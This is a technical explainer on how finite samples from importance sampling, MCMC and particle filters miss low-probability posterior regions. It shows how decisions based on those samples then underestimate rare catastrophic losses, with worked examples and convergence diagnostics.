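# How optimizers exploit posterior tails that MCMC and importance sampling leave unsampled

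## Choosing an action from posterior samples

Bayesian decision theory describes how an agent should act when it does not know the facts that affect its payoffs. The agent starts with a prior, a probability distribution over hypotheses or parameter values, and updates it with evidence to get the posterior. It then calculates each available action's average payoff under the posterior and takes the action with the highest average.

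For most realistic models, nobody can compute that average exactly. The agent usually averages instead over a finite set of draws, each a sampled hypothesis or parameter value, produced by a method such as importance sampling or Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC). This estimate can go wrong in the posterior tails, meaning any regions of low posterior probability, whether at the extremes of a parameter or somewhere in the middle. A tail may contain no draws. An action whose losses fall there looks safe, and an optimizer (any procedure that searches for the action with the highest score) may pick it for that reason.

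### The exact decision

Write θ for the unknown state of the world and D for the data. The prior p(θ) and the observation model p(D | θ), which gives the probability of the data in each possible state, together determine the posterior:

p(θ | D) ∝ p(D | θ) p(θ)

A utility function U(θ, a) gives the payoff of action a when the state is θ. The expected utility of the action is its payoff averaged over the posterior,

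EU(a) = ∫ U(θ, a) p(θ | D) dθ

and the Bayes-optimal action is the one that makes EU(a) largest. Some authors write losses in place of utilities and minimize, which comes to the same thing.

*Approximate inference for the loss-calibrated Bayesian* (Lacoste-Julien, Huszár and Ghahramani, 2011) gives the example of a nuclear power plant operator who has only a posterior over the plant's temperature. Shutting down incurs a moderate loss whatever the temperature. Keeping the plant running incurs a smaller loss unless the temperature is above a critical threshold, in which case the plant melts down.

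Suppose, for illustration, that the utility is 0 for shutting down, 1 for running below the threshold, and −2,000 for running above it. If p is the posterior probability that the temperature is above the threshold, the expected utility of running is (1 − p) − 2,000p, or 1 − 2,001p. The decision therefore depends on the posterior only through p, and running is better only if p is below 1/2,001, about 0.0005. If p is actually 0.001, running has an expected utility of −1.001, and the operator should shut down. Regret is the true expected utility of the best action minus that of the chosen action, so an operator who keeps the plant running has a regret of 1.001.

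The posterior does not depend on the utility function, so practitioners normally compute it first and think about actions afterwards. This does no harm when the posterior is exact, but Lacoste-Julien and colleagues point out that it can lead to worse decisions when the posterior is approximate. In their version of the plant, the posterior has a large peak at safe temperatures and a small one near the threshold. A bell curve fitted by one standard method covers the large peak and misses the small one. A second bell curve, which matches the posterior's mean and variance, still understates the danger enough to produce the wrong decision.

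Those errors come from forcing a two-peaked distribution into a one-peaked shape. Sampling has no such restriction, and it gives the right answer in the limit of infinitely many draws. But Kuśmierczyk, Sakaya and Klami (2019) observe in *Variational Bayesian Decision-making for Continuous Utilities* that a finite set of MCMC draws is still an approximation, and is not guaranteed to be accurate in the regions that determine the decision. This approximation error is the only problem here, and because of it the operator may still run the plant even when the prior, model and data are sound and the posterior is exactly right.

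### Averaging over draws

Given N independent draws θ₁, …, θ_N from the posterior, the sampled expected utility of an action is its average payoff over them:

ÊU(a) = (1/N) Σ U(θᵢ, a)

The agent uses the posterior draws to estimate each action's expected utility and takes the action with the highest estimate. *Bayesian decision theory for wildlife management under uncertainty* (2026), a guide for ecologists, calls the decision a "simple post-processing step" once the draws exist. This is convenient because the same draws can be used for every action and every utility function.

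For an action fixed in advance, the sampled expected utility is unbiased, meaning that it averages out to the true value over many repetitions of the sampling. The error in a single repetition depends on the spread of the payoffs. In the plant example, the payoff of running has a standard deviation of about 63, nearly all of it due to the rare meltdown. With 1,000 draws, the standard error is 63/√1,000, or about 2, which is about twice the size of the true expected payoff, −1.001.

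### Where the draws come from

Sampling directly from the posterior is seldom possible. We can usually evaluate the product p(D | θ) p(θ) at any θ, but not its integral over θ, which we would need to normalize it into a probability density. The three common alternatives use only the unnormalized product.

**Importance sampling** takes its draws from a different, easier distribution and corrects for the difference afterwards. In the outline that Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, give, it goes as follows:

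1. Choose a proposal distribution q that is easy to draw from and take N draws from it. It must give positive density to every θ that the posterior allows.
2. Give each draw an importance weight, the ratio of posterior to proposal density at that point. A draw from a place where the posterior is twice as dense as the proposal gets a weight of 2.
3. Divide each weight by the sum of all the weights. The missing constant in the posterior cancels at this step.

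The sampled expected utility is then a weighted average of the payoffs. Normalizing the weights introduces a small bias, which typically shrinks in proportion to 1/N. If the proposal fits the posterior badly, a few draws may carry nearly all the weight, a problem called weight degeneracy.

**Markov chain Monte Carlo** produces draws one after another, each starting from the last. Robert (2015), in *The Metropolis-Hastings algorithm*, compares it to a visitor in a blacked-out museum who views a painting with a small torch, patch by patch. The simplest version, the Metropolis algorithm, repeats these steps:

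1. From the current value θ, take a random step to a candidate θ′, with steps in opposite directions equally likely.
2. Compute the ratio of the posterior density at θ′ to that at θ. Here too the missing constant cancels.
3. If the ratio is 1 or more, move to θ′. If it is less than 1, move with a probability equal to the ratio, and otherwise stay put and record the old value again.

The Metropolis algorithm accepts a candidate with a fifth of the current density one time in five. Hastings's generalization adds a correction for asymmetric proposals. In a toy run of 10,000 iterations, Robert found that the chain changed value only about 5,000 times, so about half of the recorded draws repeated the previous one. Even accepted moves usually land close by, and visits to any one region tend to come in correlated clusters.

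**Particle filters** are for a state that changes over time, such as the position of a robot. Their draws, which carry weights and move from one time step to the next, go by the name of particles. The first working version was the bootstrap filter, for which *Sequential Monte Carlo Methods for System Identification* (2015) credits Gordon and colleagues with an early and influential derivation in 1993. One round has three steps:

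1. Move every particle forward at random according to a model of how the state changes.
2. Weight each particle by the probability of the newest measurement, given that particle's state.
3. Resample: draw N particles from the weighted set, with probability proportional to weight, and reset the weights to be equal.

Resampling replaces low-weight particles with copies of high-weight ones. *Risk Sensitive Particle Filters* (Thrun, Langford and Verma, 2001) is an early paper on the problem this creates for decisions, and uses a Space Shuttle engine as its example. An engine failure is so unlikely, even given some evidence for it, that a filter that allocates particles in proportion to posterior probability may have none that represent a failure, even though the mission could be lost if a failure goes undetected.

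### Effective sample size

A thousand weighted or correlated draws usually give less precise estimates than a thousand independent ones. The effective sample size (ESS) is the number of independent, equally weighted posterior draws that would give about the same precision.

For weighted draws there is a short derivation, which Elvira and colleagues take from the statistician Art Owen. Suppose that the payoffs are independent with variance σ² and the weights w are fixed numbers. The weighted average then has variance σ² Σw² / (Σw)², while a plain average of n payoffs has variance σ²/n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives

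ESS = (Σw)² / Σw²

Five draws with weights 6, 1, 1, 1 and 1 have an effective sample size (ESS) of 2.5, which is the square of the summed weights (100) divided by the sum of the squared weights (40). The ESS of N draws is N when the weights are equal and 1 when a single draw has all the weight. Users of particle filters often resample only when the ESS drops below some fraction of N, and *Particle Filter Made Simple* (2025) gives N/2 as a common choice.

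For a chain the loss comes from correlation between successive draws. If ρₜ is the correlation between draws t steps apart,

ESS = N / (1 + 2 Σρₜ)

where the sum runs over t = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Let the correlation halve with each step: 0.5, 0.25, 0.125, …. These add up to 1, the denominator is 3, and a chain of 3,000 draws has an ESS of 1,000.

Both formulas are easy to over-interpret. Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues (2019) caution in *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization* that the chain formula measures precision in estimating the posterior mean. The same chain can do much better or much worse for other quantities, and those that depend critically on the tail are usually harder to estimate. The weight formula omits the payoff function. Elvira and colleagues show that this can hide large errors even when the proposal matches the posterior exactly. In their example, both are standard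 normal, so every weight equals 1 and the ESS is exactly N. They use the draws to estimate the probability that |θ| exceeds some cutoff. As the cutoff moves outward, the error relative to the true probability grows without bound, while the ESS stays at N.

The relative standard error for an event of probability p is √((1 − p)/(Np)), where N is the number of draws. With 1,000 draws, it is about 14% at a cutoff of 2, where p is 0.046, and about 100% at a cutoff of 3.29, where p is 0.001.

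### What a thousand perfect draws can miss

So even ideal draws have a limit, and one can calculate it. Fix a region of the parameter space before sampling, and let p be its posterior probability. One draw misses the region with probability 1 − p. Independent draws multiply, so the chance that all N of them miss is

(1 − p)^N

which for small p is close to e^(−Np). With N = 1,000 this comes to 5% for p = 0.003 and 37% for p = 0.001. A region that has positive posterior probability but contains no draw is an empty region.

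A sample of N draws contains, on average, Np draws from a fixed region with probability p. When p = 1/N, that average is one, but the sample still misses the region 37% of the time. The chance of missing it is about 50% at p = 0.7/N and 90% at p = 0.1/N. The resolution limit is therefore about 1/N, and a fixed region with a probability much below that usually goes unsampled. Lowering the limit takes proportionally more draws, so a sample needs about a million draws to contain, on average, one from a region with a probability of one in a million.

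The same formula also gives an upper limit on p when none of the N draws fell in the region. At the usual 95% level, the limit is the value of p that solves (1 − p)^N = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives N ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and since ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, the limit is about 3/N. This is the "rule of three", which drug-safety specialists use when a side effect has not appeared in any trial participant. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples above 30 and warns against reading "zero events detected" as proof that a treatment does not cause the effect.

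By this rule, if none of the plant operator's 1,000 draws is above the threshold, meltdown probabilities up to 0.003 remain plausible. That is six times 1/2,001, the level at which running the plant stops being worthwhile. Lowering the upper limit to 1/2,001 would take about 6,000 independent draws, all below the threshold.

The rule also holds only for a region chosen before looking at the draws. If a posterior is divided into 1,000 regions of probability 0.001 each, 1,000 independent draws will miss about 368 of them, which together hold about 37% of the posterior probability. The sample contains no information about what an action would do in any of the missed regions.

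### The decision goes wrong

In the operator's problem with p = 0.001 and 1,000 perfect draws, 37% of samples contain no draw above the threshold. Running then scores exactly 1 and shutting down scores 0, so the operator keeps the plant running. The operator also sees no sign of uncertainty in the draws, because all 1,000 payoffs are identical and the standard error estimated from them is zero, although the true standard error is 2. In the other 63% of samples, at least one draw lies above the threshold, so running scores −1.001 or lower and the operator shuts the plant down.

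The problem gets worse when the harm is rarer and larger. In the table, the probability of a meltdown falls as its cost rises, so the true expected utility of running barely changes.

| Probability of a meltdown | Payoff in a meltdown | True expected utility of running | Chance that 1,000 draws favour running |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −200 | −1.01 | 3% |
| 0.001 | −2,000 | −1.00 | 37% |
| 0.0001 | −20,000 | −1.00 | 90% |

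The three plants are about equally bad choices. For the first, ten draws on average land above the threshold, and the operator chooses wrongly only if four or fewer do. For the last, the region's probability is far below the resolution limit, so the operator usually chooses wrongly.

When the action to evaluate is fixed in advance, a sample can also make it look too risky. If a meltdown means a loss of 2,000 and has a probability of 0.0001, running is the right choice, with an expected utility of 0.8. Yet about one sample in ten contains a draw above the threshold, and an operator with such a sample shuts down unnecessarily. An optimizer that compares many actions on the same draws tends to underestimate risk more often than it overestimates it, because the actions that rank highest tend to be those whose losses the draws happened to miss. This bias is known as the selection effect.

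## How importance sampling loses the tail

Importance weights correct for drawing from the proposal instead of the posterior, but only on average over many repetitions. Within one sample, they only rescale existing draws, so they can't represent a region that the proposal reaches so rarely that a sample of ordinary size has no draws there.

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling*, illustrate this with two binomial distributions. Let the unknown θ be a whole number from 0 to 100. The proposal is Binomial(100, 0.5), the number of heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin, and centres on 50. The posterior is Binomial(100, 0.7), which centres on 70. The importance weight of a draw is

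w(θ) = 1.4^θ × 0.6^(100 − θ)

so each extra head multiplies the weight by 7/3. The weight is 0.00016 at θ = 50, 0.78 at 60, 54 at 65 and about 3,700 at 70. Importance weights always average 1 under the proposal, but here a typical draw has a weight near zero, and rare draws with enormous weights make up the average. One draw at 65 outweighs 300,000 draws at 50. This is how weight degeneracy arises.

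Two quantities measure how far the posterior is from the proposal. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log w over the posterior, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. The chi-squared divergence is the average of w over the posterior, minus 1. In the table, the proposal stays at Binomial(100, 0.5) while the posterior moves away from it.

| Posterior | KL divergence (nats) | exp(KL) | Chi-squared + 1 |
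|---|---|---|---|
| Binomial(100, 0.55) | 0.5 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| Binomial(100, 0.6) | 2.0 | 7.5 | 51 |
| Binomial(100, 0.7) | 8.2 | 3,700 | 2.8 million |
| Binomial(100, 0.8) | 19.3 | 235 million | 23 trillion |

The last two columns are rival estimates of how many draws the sampler needs.

### The exp(KL) threshold

Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that about exp(KL) draws are both necessary and sufficient, under conditions that matter in practice. Their Theorem 1.1 has two halves. If N = exp(KL + t) for some t ≥ 0, the expected absolute error of the estimate is at most

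R × (e^(−t/4) + 2√P(log w > KL + t/2))

where R is the root-mean-square payoff under the posterior and P is posterior probability. If instead N = exp(KL − t), the average weight in the sample, which ought to be 1, reaches 1 − δ with probability at most

e^(−t/2) + P(log w ≤ KL − t/2) / (1 − δ)

The proposal must have positive density wherever the posterior does, and R must be finite. The most important condition is that log w stays close to its mean under the posterior, because otherwise the P terms never become small. If log w typically differs from its mean by s nats, the theorem places the threshold only between exp(KL − O(s)) and exp(KL + O(s)). The necessary half of the theorem concerns the worst-case payoff function, which is the constant 1, so a particular payoff may need fewer draws.

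In the binomial example, the threshold is exp(8.2), or about 3,700 draws. But log w has a standard deviation of 3.9 nats under the posterior, so moving one standard deviation in either direction changes the threshold by a factor of almost 50, to about 80 draws or about 180,000.

By direct calculation, 71% of the posterior's probability lies above 67, but only 0.02% of the proposal's does. A sample of 1,000 draws from the proposal has an 82% chance of containing nothing above 67, and a sample of 3,700 has a 47% chance. Even a million draws have a 43% chance of containing nothing above 73, where the posterior has 22% of its probability. The threshold is best treated as an order-of-magnitude estimate, and a rough one in a problem this small.

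The example also shows that the word "tail" can mislead. The tail of the proposal may contain most of the posterior mass, so importance sampling can miss the bulk of the posterior for the same reason it misses the rare parts.

### How an unlikely event gets probability 1

Theorem 1.2 extends the threshold to the self-normalized estimate, which divides the weights by their sum. To prove the converse, suppose that the agent has only N = exp(KL − t) draws.

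1. Set a cutoff a = exp(KL − t/2), and consider the event that w(θ) is at most a.
2. Weights average 1 under the proposal, so the chance that a single draw has a weight above a is at most 1/a. (This is Markov's inequality: a non-negative quantity with mean 1 cannot exceed a more than 1/a of the time.)
3. The chance that any of the N draws has a weight above a is therefore at most N/a, which equals e^(−t/2).
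4. If no draw does, every draw lies inside the event. The numerator and denominator of the self-normalized estimate are then the same sum, and the estimated probability of the event is exactly 1.
5. The event's true posterior probability is P(log w ≤ KL − t/2). When log w clusters tightly around its mean, this is close to 0.

With ten draws in the binomial example, there is an 84% chance that none exceeds 60. The estimated probability that θ exceeds 60 is then 0, while the true probability is about 2%.

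The effect is far stronger in larger problems. With 10,000 trials instead of 100 and the same success probabilities, the divergence grows to 823 nats, but the standard deviation of log w grows only to 39. With t = 200, the agent can take about 10^270 draws. The event in step 1 then has a true probability of about 0.5%, but the chance that its estimated probability differs from 1 is at most e^(−100).

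The region where the importance weights are high matters for a decision, but the draws can miss it entirely. If they do, an action that does well where the weights are low and loses heavily where they are high gets an estimated expected utility that includes none of those losses. Normalizing hides the omission, because the weights of the draws always add up to 1.

### Rare regions

Theorems 1.1 and 1.2 concern absolute error, which is too lenient a standard for a rare catastrophe. An estimate of 0 for a probability of 0.001 is off by only 0.001, yet it reversed the power plant operator's decision. Theorem 1.3 concerns relative error. Let A be a region with posterior probability p, and let KL_A be the divergence from the proposal of the posterior conditioned on A, meaning restricted to A and rescaled to sum to 1. Getting the ratio of the estimate to p close to 1 takes about exp(KL_A) draws,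 again provided that the log-weights cluster around their mean.

When the proposal is the posterior itself, the conditional distribution is 1/p times as dense as the posterior everywhere in A. So KL_A = log(1/p), and the theorem requires about 1/p draws, which is the resolution limit for independent posterior draws. The log-weight is constant in A, so the concentration condition holds exactly.

In the binomial example, the event A = {θ ≥ 80} has posterior probability 0.016. Reaching the threshold takes about 60 draws from the posterior. It takes about 2.6 billion draws from Binomial(100, 0.5), because that proposal is centred on 50, on the opposite side of the posterior from A. A proposal centred on 80 would need about three draws, which is the reason for designing proposals around payoffs.

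*Beyond exponential tilting* (Li, Reimann and colleagues, 2026) extends the theorem to rare events in systems driven by random noise. It also points out that with too few draws, the estimate is very likely to fall well below the true probability, because the draws that would have most of the weight have not yet appeared. An agent that uses such an estimate for a harmful region will usually underestimate the risk.

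Engineers often shift the proposal to the most likely point of the rare event. Li and colleagues show that as the noise level ε shrinks and the event becomes rarer, direct sampling needs exponentially many draws, while the shifted proposal needs a number that grows only as 1/√ε. The number still grows because the region's probability concentrates in a thin strip just inside its boundary, while the shifted proposal spreads its draws much more widely, so a shrinking share of them has non-negligible weight.

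Their paper also notes that its guarantees are weak. The bound on the error falls only as N^(−1/4), whereas ordinary sampling error falls as N^(−1/2). With 100/p posterior draws, for example, the bound on the average relative error is 32%, although the actual standard error is about 10%. The theorems locate the threshold well but bound the error beyond it only loosely.

### The chi-squared criterion

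The older way to choose N is to look at the variance of the weights, which leads to the chi-squared divergence. Sanz-Alonso and Wang (2020), in *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling*, give the following guarantee for self-normalized estimates. If payoffs lie between −1 and 1, the mean squared error is at most

4(χ² + 1)/N

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence of the posterior from the proposal. This requires no concentration condition. For the binomial example, it guarantees a root-mean-square error of 0.1 only with about 1.1 billion draws.

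They also prove a partial converse. If the sample size grows more slowly than χ² + 1, by any fixed power, as the posterior and proposal move apart, the error for some bounded payoff does not shrink. This result requires that the weights not vary too much under the posterior. They verified this condition for very precise measurements and for very vague priors, but it may fail when the number of dimensions grows.

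In the binomial example, the KL criterion gives 3,700 draws and the chi-squared criterion gives 2.8 million, about 750 times as many. The chi-squared divergence averages the weights, so a few very large ones can dominate it, while the KL divergence averages their logarithms. Chatterjee and Diaconis take the gap as evidence that the variance criterion requires more draws than necessary, which is fair for many payoffs. But the direct calculation above showed a substantial chance of losing a fifth of the posterior even at a million draws, so the KL figure is too low for an agent whose losses lie in the highest-weight region.

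*Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (Sanz-Alonso, 2016) derives both criteria from one argument. A set of N normalized weights can be only so far from equal weights. The extreme case, with all the weight on one draw, is log N away in KL divergence and N − 1 away in chi-squared divergence. If the posterior is further than that from the proposal, no weighting of N draws can represent it. The argument covers only weights that need no normalizing. The paper's working rule, drawn from this argument, is to use the chi-squared count when it is finite and exp(KL) otherwise.

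An example from Li and colleagues shows how easily the chi-squared divergence can be infinite. The posterior is a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, the proposal is a normal with mean 0 and variance 1/2, and the rare region is everything above some cutoff. The proposal's density falls so fast that the variance of the estimate is infinite at every sample size, but the KL divergence is still finite. For a cutoff of 2, exp(KL_A) is about 550, compared with 44 for draws from the posterior itself.

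### Collapse in many dimensions

When the components of θ are independent, their log-weights and KL divergences add, so the numbers of draws they require multiply. In the binomial example, each of the 100 trials contributes 0.082 nats. Doubling the trials to 200 squares the threshold of 3,700 draws, raising it to about 14 million.

Many methods use the prior as the proposal and weight the draws by how well they fit the data, and they have the same problem. For one parameter with a standard normal prior, measured once as 1 with a noise standard deviation of 0.1, the formula that Sanz-Alonso and Wang derive for such problems gives χ² + 1 of about 12. With five such parameters, it gives about 215,000. They note that the ESS is roughly N/(χ² + 1), so a million prior draws are equivalent to about five posterior draws. More precise measurements make this worse because they pull the posterior further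 from the prior.

In particle filters, the weights collapse onto a single particle. Bengtsson, Bickel and Li (2008) proved in *Curse-of-dimensionality revisited* that the largest normalized weight converges to 1 unless the number of particles grows exponentially in the cube root of the dimension. Simulations in *Obstacles to high-dimensional particle filtering* (Snyder, Bengtsson and colleagues, 2008) imply that the filter needs at least 10^11 particles even for a simple case, a state with 200 independent normal components, each measured separately with independent normal errors. The weather models that motivated the work have far more components.

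The number of samples importance sampling needs depends only indirectly on dimension. Snyder and colleagues find that it grows exponentially with the variance of the log-likelihood of the observations, which need not rise with dimension. If a model has millions of parameters but the data inform only a few of them, the importance weights behave as they would in a much smaller problem.

### How resampling deletes hypotheses

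Resampling evens out the weights in a particle filter, but it also leaves the particles as copies of a few ancestors. *Fight sample degeneracy and impoverishment in particle filters*, a review by Li, Sun and colleagues (2013), calls this side effect impoverishment and reports that it is more severe when the degeneracy before resampling was worse.

If the filter draws the new particles independently, the formula for an empty region applies here too, so with 1,000 particles, a hypothesis with 0.1% of the total weight has a 37% chance of disappearing in one round. The loss is usually permanent, because later rounds only move and reweight the existing particles. Only the random motion step can bring the hypothesis back, and it seldom does so for a rare fault.

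Suppose new measurements later favour the lost hypothesis by 1,000 to 1. Exact updating would raise its probability from 0.001 to 0.5, but in the filter it stays at zero.

A particle filter can lose a hypothesis without any evidence against it. Suppose 5 of 1,000 particles represent a fault that the motion step can neither create nor repair, and every new measurement fits the fault and normal operation equally well. The exact posterior probability of the fault then stays at 0.5%. If the filter resamples every round, the number of fault particles drifts at random until it reaches 0 or 1,000, and then stays there. Because each round of resampling is unbiased, the expected share of fault particles remains 0.5%. The number must therefore end at 1,000 in 0.5% of runs and at 0 in the other 99.5%, so almost every run loses the fault.

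Resampling only when the ESS is low slows this loss, because the filter has fewer chances to drop particles. Another common repair, called roughening, adds a little random noise to each resampled particle to fill the gaps between nearby copies. Roughening does not help with a separate, distant hypothesis, such as a failed valve when every particle represents a working one.

### Capping and smoothing the weights

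Since a few large weights cause most of the variance, a natural response is to limit them. In the proof of Theorem 1.1, Chatterjee and Diaconis drop the contribution of any draw whose weight exceeds a cutoff a. The variance is then at most R²a/N, but the estimate acquires a bias of up to R√P(w > a). This bound depends on how much posterior probability lies where the weights are large, which is where the proposal undersamples.

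More often, practitioners cap large weights and keep the draws. In the binomial example with 10,000 draws, the average uncapped weight has a standard deviation of about 17 around its true value of 1. Capping the weights at 100 reduces that standard deviation to at most 0.1, but it also biases the estimates. The posterior probability that θ is at least 66 is 84%, yet the estimate from the capped and normalized weights settles near 35% however many draws the agent takes. An action whose losses occur when θ is above 66 therefore looks better than it is, and the small variance makes the estimate look reliable. If the losses occurred at low values of θ, capping would exaggerate them.

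Pareto-smoothed importance sampling is a more careful compromise. As *Yes, but Did It Work?* (2018) sets it out, the method has four steps:

1. Take the largest weights. Out of N, it uses N/5 or 3√N, whichever is smaller, so about 95 out of 1,000.
2. Fit a generalized Pareto distribution to them. This is a family of curves for the upper tails of distributions, with a shape parameter k that is larger when the tail is heavier.
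3. Replace these weights by the values that the fitted curve would lead one to expect, in order of size.
4. Cap every weight at the largest raw weight in the sample.

The smoothed weights give a smaller mean squared error than raw or simply capped weights. The fit also yields an estimate of k, called k̂ ("k-hat"), which serves as a diagnostic. If the true k is below 0.5, the weights have finite variance. According to *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015), results are very stable when k̂ is below about 1/3, usable up to about 0.7, and unreliable above that. The paper recommends that software warn the user when k̂ exceeds 0.7. It also recommends computing k̂ for the payoff multiplied by the weight, which an agent with rare large losses should do.

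In the binomial example, k̂ would be high enough to be a clear warning. From 60 to 65, the weight rises 69-fold while the proposal's chance of drawing a value at least that high falls 16-fold, which corresponds to a k of about 1.5.

But smoothing adjusts only the weights of existing draws. It puts no probability in an empty region, and step 4 stops it from extrapolating beyond the largest weight in the sample. *An importance sampling approach for reliable and efficient inference in Bayesian ordinary differential equation models* (2022) states more generally that no modification of the weights can compensate for a proposal that is too far from the posterior. k̂ is useful mainly because the agent can use it to detect such a proposal, provided that the sample contains some sign of the mismatch.

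### When the weights give no warning

The most obvious test of whether importance sampling has converged is unsound. It estimates the variance of the result from the draws and stops when that estimate is small. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove in their Theorem 2.1 that for any tolerance ε there is a sample size, depending only on ε, at which the estimated variance falls below ε with probability at least 1 − 4ε. This holds for every proposal and posterior, and for every payoff function with a mean square of at most 1. Some problems need far more draws than others, so a test that passes at the same sample size for all of them cannot detect convergence.

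The theorem has little practical relevance, because for ε = 0.1 it allows a sample size as large as 10^303. In the more telling binomial example, Chatterjee and Diaconis plotted the estimated standard deviation of the average weight for samples of up to a million draws, and it stayed fairly small. The true standard deviation is about 53 at 1,000 draws and 1.7 at a million. Nearly all the variance comes from values missing from the sample, so the estimate omits it.

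They have no such proof for diagnostics that use normalized weights, such as the ESS, but they suspect that any check that relies on an importance sampling estimate has a similar problem. They propose instead using the expected share of the total weight carried by the largest draw, estimated by repeating the whole sampling procedure. A small share, such as 0.01, suggests that N is large enough. This measure detected the failure in the binomial example. In a harder problem studied by the computer scientist Donald Knuth, involving random paths across a 10 × 10 grid that never cross themselves, the share was above 0.2 at 1,000 draws and tiny at 100,000.

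But they also give a case in which it fails. Suppose θ takes one of K values and the proposal is uniform over them. The posterior gives probability 1/(2K) to each of the first K − 1 values and the remainder, just over one half, to the last. The weight is then 1/2 at every value except the last, where it is (K + 1)/2.

With K equal to a million and 1,000 draws, there is a 99.9% chance that the sample misses the last value, which holds half of the posterior. If it does, every draw has the same weight, so the ESS is exactly 1,000, the maximum, and no draw has more than 0.001 of the total weight. Pareto smoothing can't fit a tail to the weights because they don't vary. The sample is therefore indistinguishable from a perfect one by any of these checks.

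The KL threshold doesn't help either. In this example exp(KL) is about 500, so 1,000 draws would seem to be enough. The theorem gives no useful guarantee here because log w is about −0.7 for half of the posterior and 13 for the other half, so it is never close to its mean. The chi-squared count of 250,000 is closer to the correct number, which is about a million. Theorem 1.3 gives that number when applied to the last value alone, but applying it requires knowing about the region that the sample has missed.

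An agent who knew the posterior's normalizing constant could notice a problem, since the weights would average 1/2 instead of 1, but in most Bayesian problems nobody knows the constant. Suppose an action has utility 1 at each of the ordinary values and −10 at the last. Its sampled expected utility is exactly 1, with an estimated standard error of zero, but its true expected utility is about −4.5.

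## How a Markov chain misses the tail

A Markov chain needs no importance weights. As it runs longer, the share of its draws in any region approaches that region's posterior probability. But a finite run can miss a region entirely, and is more likely to do so than the same number of independent draws, because each draw starts from the last one.

### Clustered visits

A chain that enters a rare region usually stays for several steps before it leaves. Suppose the region has posterior probability p and visits come in clusters of c draws on average. A run of N draws still contains Np draws from the region on average, but they belong to only about Np/c separate clusters. If the chain forgets its past between clusters, the number of clusters roughly follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare independent events. The chance that there are none, which leaves the region empty,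 is then about

exp(−Np/c)

With N = 10,000, p = 0.001 and c = 20, this is exp(−0.5), or 61%. For 10,000 independent draws it is exp(−10), or 0.005%.

The estimate of p is still unbiased, but it is zero in 61% of runs and averages about 0.0025 in the rest, two and a half times the true value. If the chain has the same chance of leaving at every step of a visit, the relative standard error is √((2c − 1)/(Np)), which is about 200% here, compared with 32% for independent draws.

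Clustering raises the resolution limit from 1/N to about c/N, here from 0.0001 to 0.002. The rule of three becomes 3c/N, so 10,000 draws with none in the region are compatible with a probability as high as 0.006. But an agent can't easily make this correction, because a chain that has never visited a region contains no direct evidence of how long a visit lasts.

The exponential form holds quite generally. In *Markov Chain Hitting Times*, Aldous uses a clustering argument to estimate how long a chain takes to reach a rarely visited set when the chain's long-run distribution is known but its step-by-step behaviour is hard to calculate. In *Stationary hitting times on vertex-transitive graphs*, Berestycki, Hermon and Teyssier (2026) prove a refined version of the exponential approximation for every reversible chain that starts from its long-run distribution. Metropolis chains are reversible,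 meaning that in the long run they make each move as often as its reverse. In practice most chains start somewhere else, often near the centre of the posterior, which makes an early visit to the tail even less likely.

### The extremal index

In extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima and other extremes, 1/c is called the extremal index. Let p be the probability that a single draw exceeds a threshold, and let the threshold rise with the number of draws N so that Np stays fixed. If the probability that no draw exceeds the threshold approaches exp(−Np × k), then k is the extremal index. It lies between 0 and 1, and equals 1 for independent draws. Under a mild condition on how fast the chain's dependence on its past decays, it is the reciprocal of the mean cluster size far out in the tail.

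*Extremal Indices, Geometric Ergodicity of Markov Chains, and MCMC* (Roberts, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2008) works out the extremal index for the basic, or random-walk, Metropolis algorithm with a single parameter. The index depends on how fast the posterior density falls.

| Upper tail of the posterior | Example | Mean cluster size far out |
|---|---|---|
| Lighter than exponential | Normal | 2 |
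| Exponential | Exponential | More than 2, depending on the step size |
| Heavier than exponential | Student t, Pareto | Grows without limit |

The value of 2 comes from how the chain moves far out in a normal tail, where the density drops so steeply that the chain rejects nearly every outward step and records its current value again. It accepts every inward step, and nearly all of those take it back below the threshold. The chain proposes inward and outward steps equally often, so the visit ends with probability one half at each step and lasts two draws on average. Even under these favourable conditions, the chain takes twice as long as independent sampling to reach an extreme level. At moderate thresholds, or with small steps, visits usually last longer.

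In an exponential tail, the chain accepts some outward steps, so it tends to stay in the tail for a while once it gets there. Roberts and colleagues use the example of an exponential posterior with mean 1 and steps drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. They leave the extremal index as a formula, which works out to about 0.09, so draws far out in the tail come in clusters of about 11 on average. The region above 6.9 has a probability of 0.001, and a chain of 10,000 draws has about a 40% chance of missing it.

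The problem is much worse with heavy tails. A draw from far out in such a tail typically exceeds the threshold by a wide margin, which grows as the threshold rises, so a chain with steps of a fixed typical size needs more and more steps to get back below it. Roberts and colleagues prove that the index is zero in this case, which means that as N grows, the chance that N draws include one from the outermost 1/N of the posterior falls to zero, whereas for independent draws it stays at 63%.

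The Cauchy distribution is symmetric and has tails so heavy that its mean does not exist. When it is centred on 0 with scale 1, the probability of a value more than 637 from 0 is 0.001. A free random walk with steps of standard deviation 1 typically travels about 100 in 10,000 steps, and a Metropolis chain proposing the same steps travels less because it rejects some outward moves. A chain of that length that starts near the centre therefore has practically no chance of getting 637 from 0, which takes on the order of 637², or about 400,000, steps.

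Roberts and colleagues suggest that this helps explain the common observation that MCMC chains find the peaks of a posterior but tend to understate its spread.

### Tail weight and the rate of convergence

Related theory covers how fast a chain approaches its target, the posterior. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. A chain is geometrically ergodic if the total variation distance between the distribution of its nth draw and the posterior is at most Cρⁿ, where ρ is a constant below 1 and C depends only on the starting point.

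Mengersen and Tweedie (1996), in *Rates of Convergence of the Hastings and Metropolis Algorithms*, found that whether random-walk Metropolis is geometrically ergodic again depends on the tail. For symmetric one-dimensional posteriors with smooth enough tails, the chain is geometrically ergodic if the slope of the log density far from the centre settles at a negative value or keeps getting steeper, but not if it levels off to zero. The chain is therefore geometrically ergodic for a normal posterior but not for a Student t. In several dimensions, exponential tails are not enough, because the contours of the density must also be smooth.

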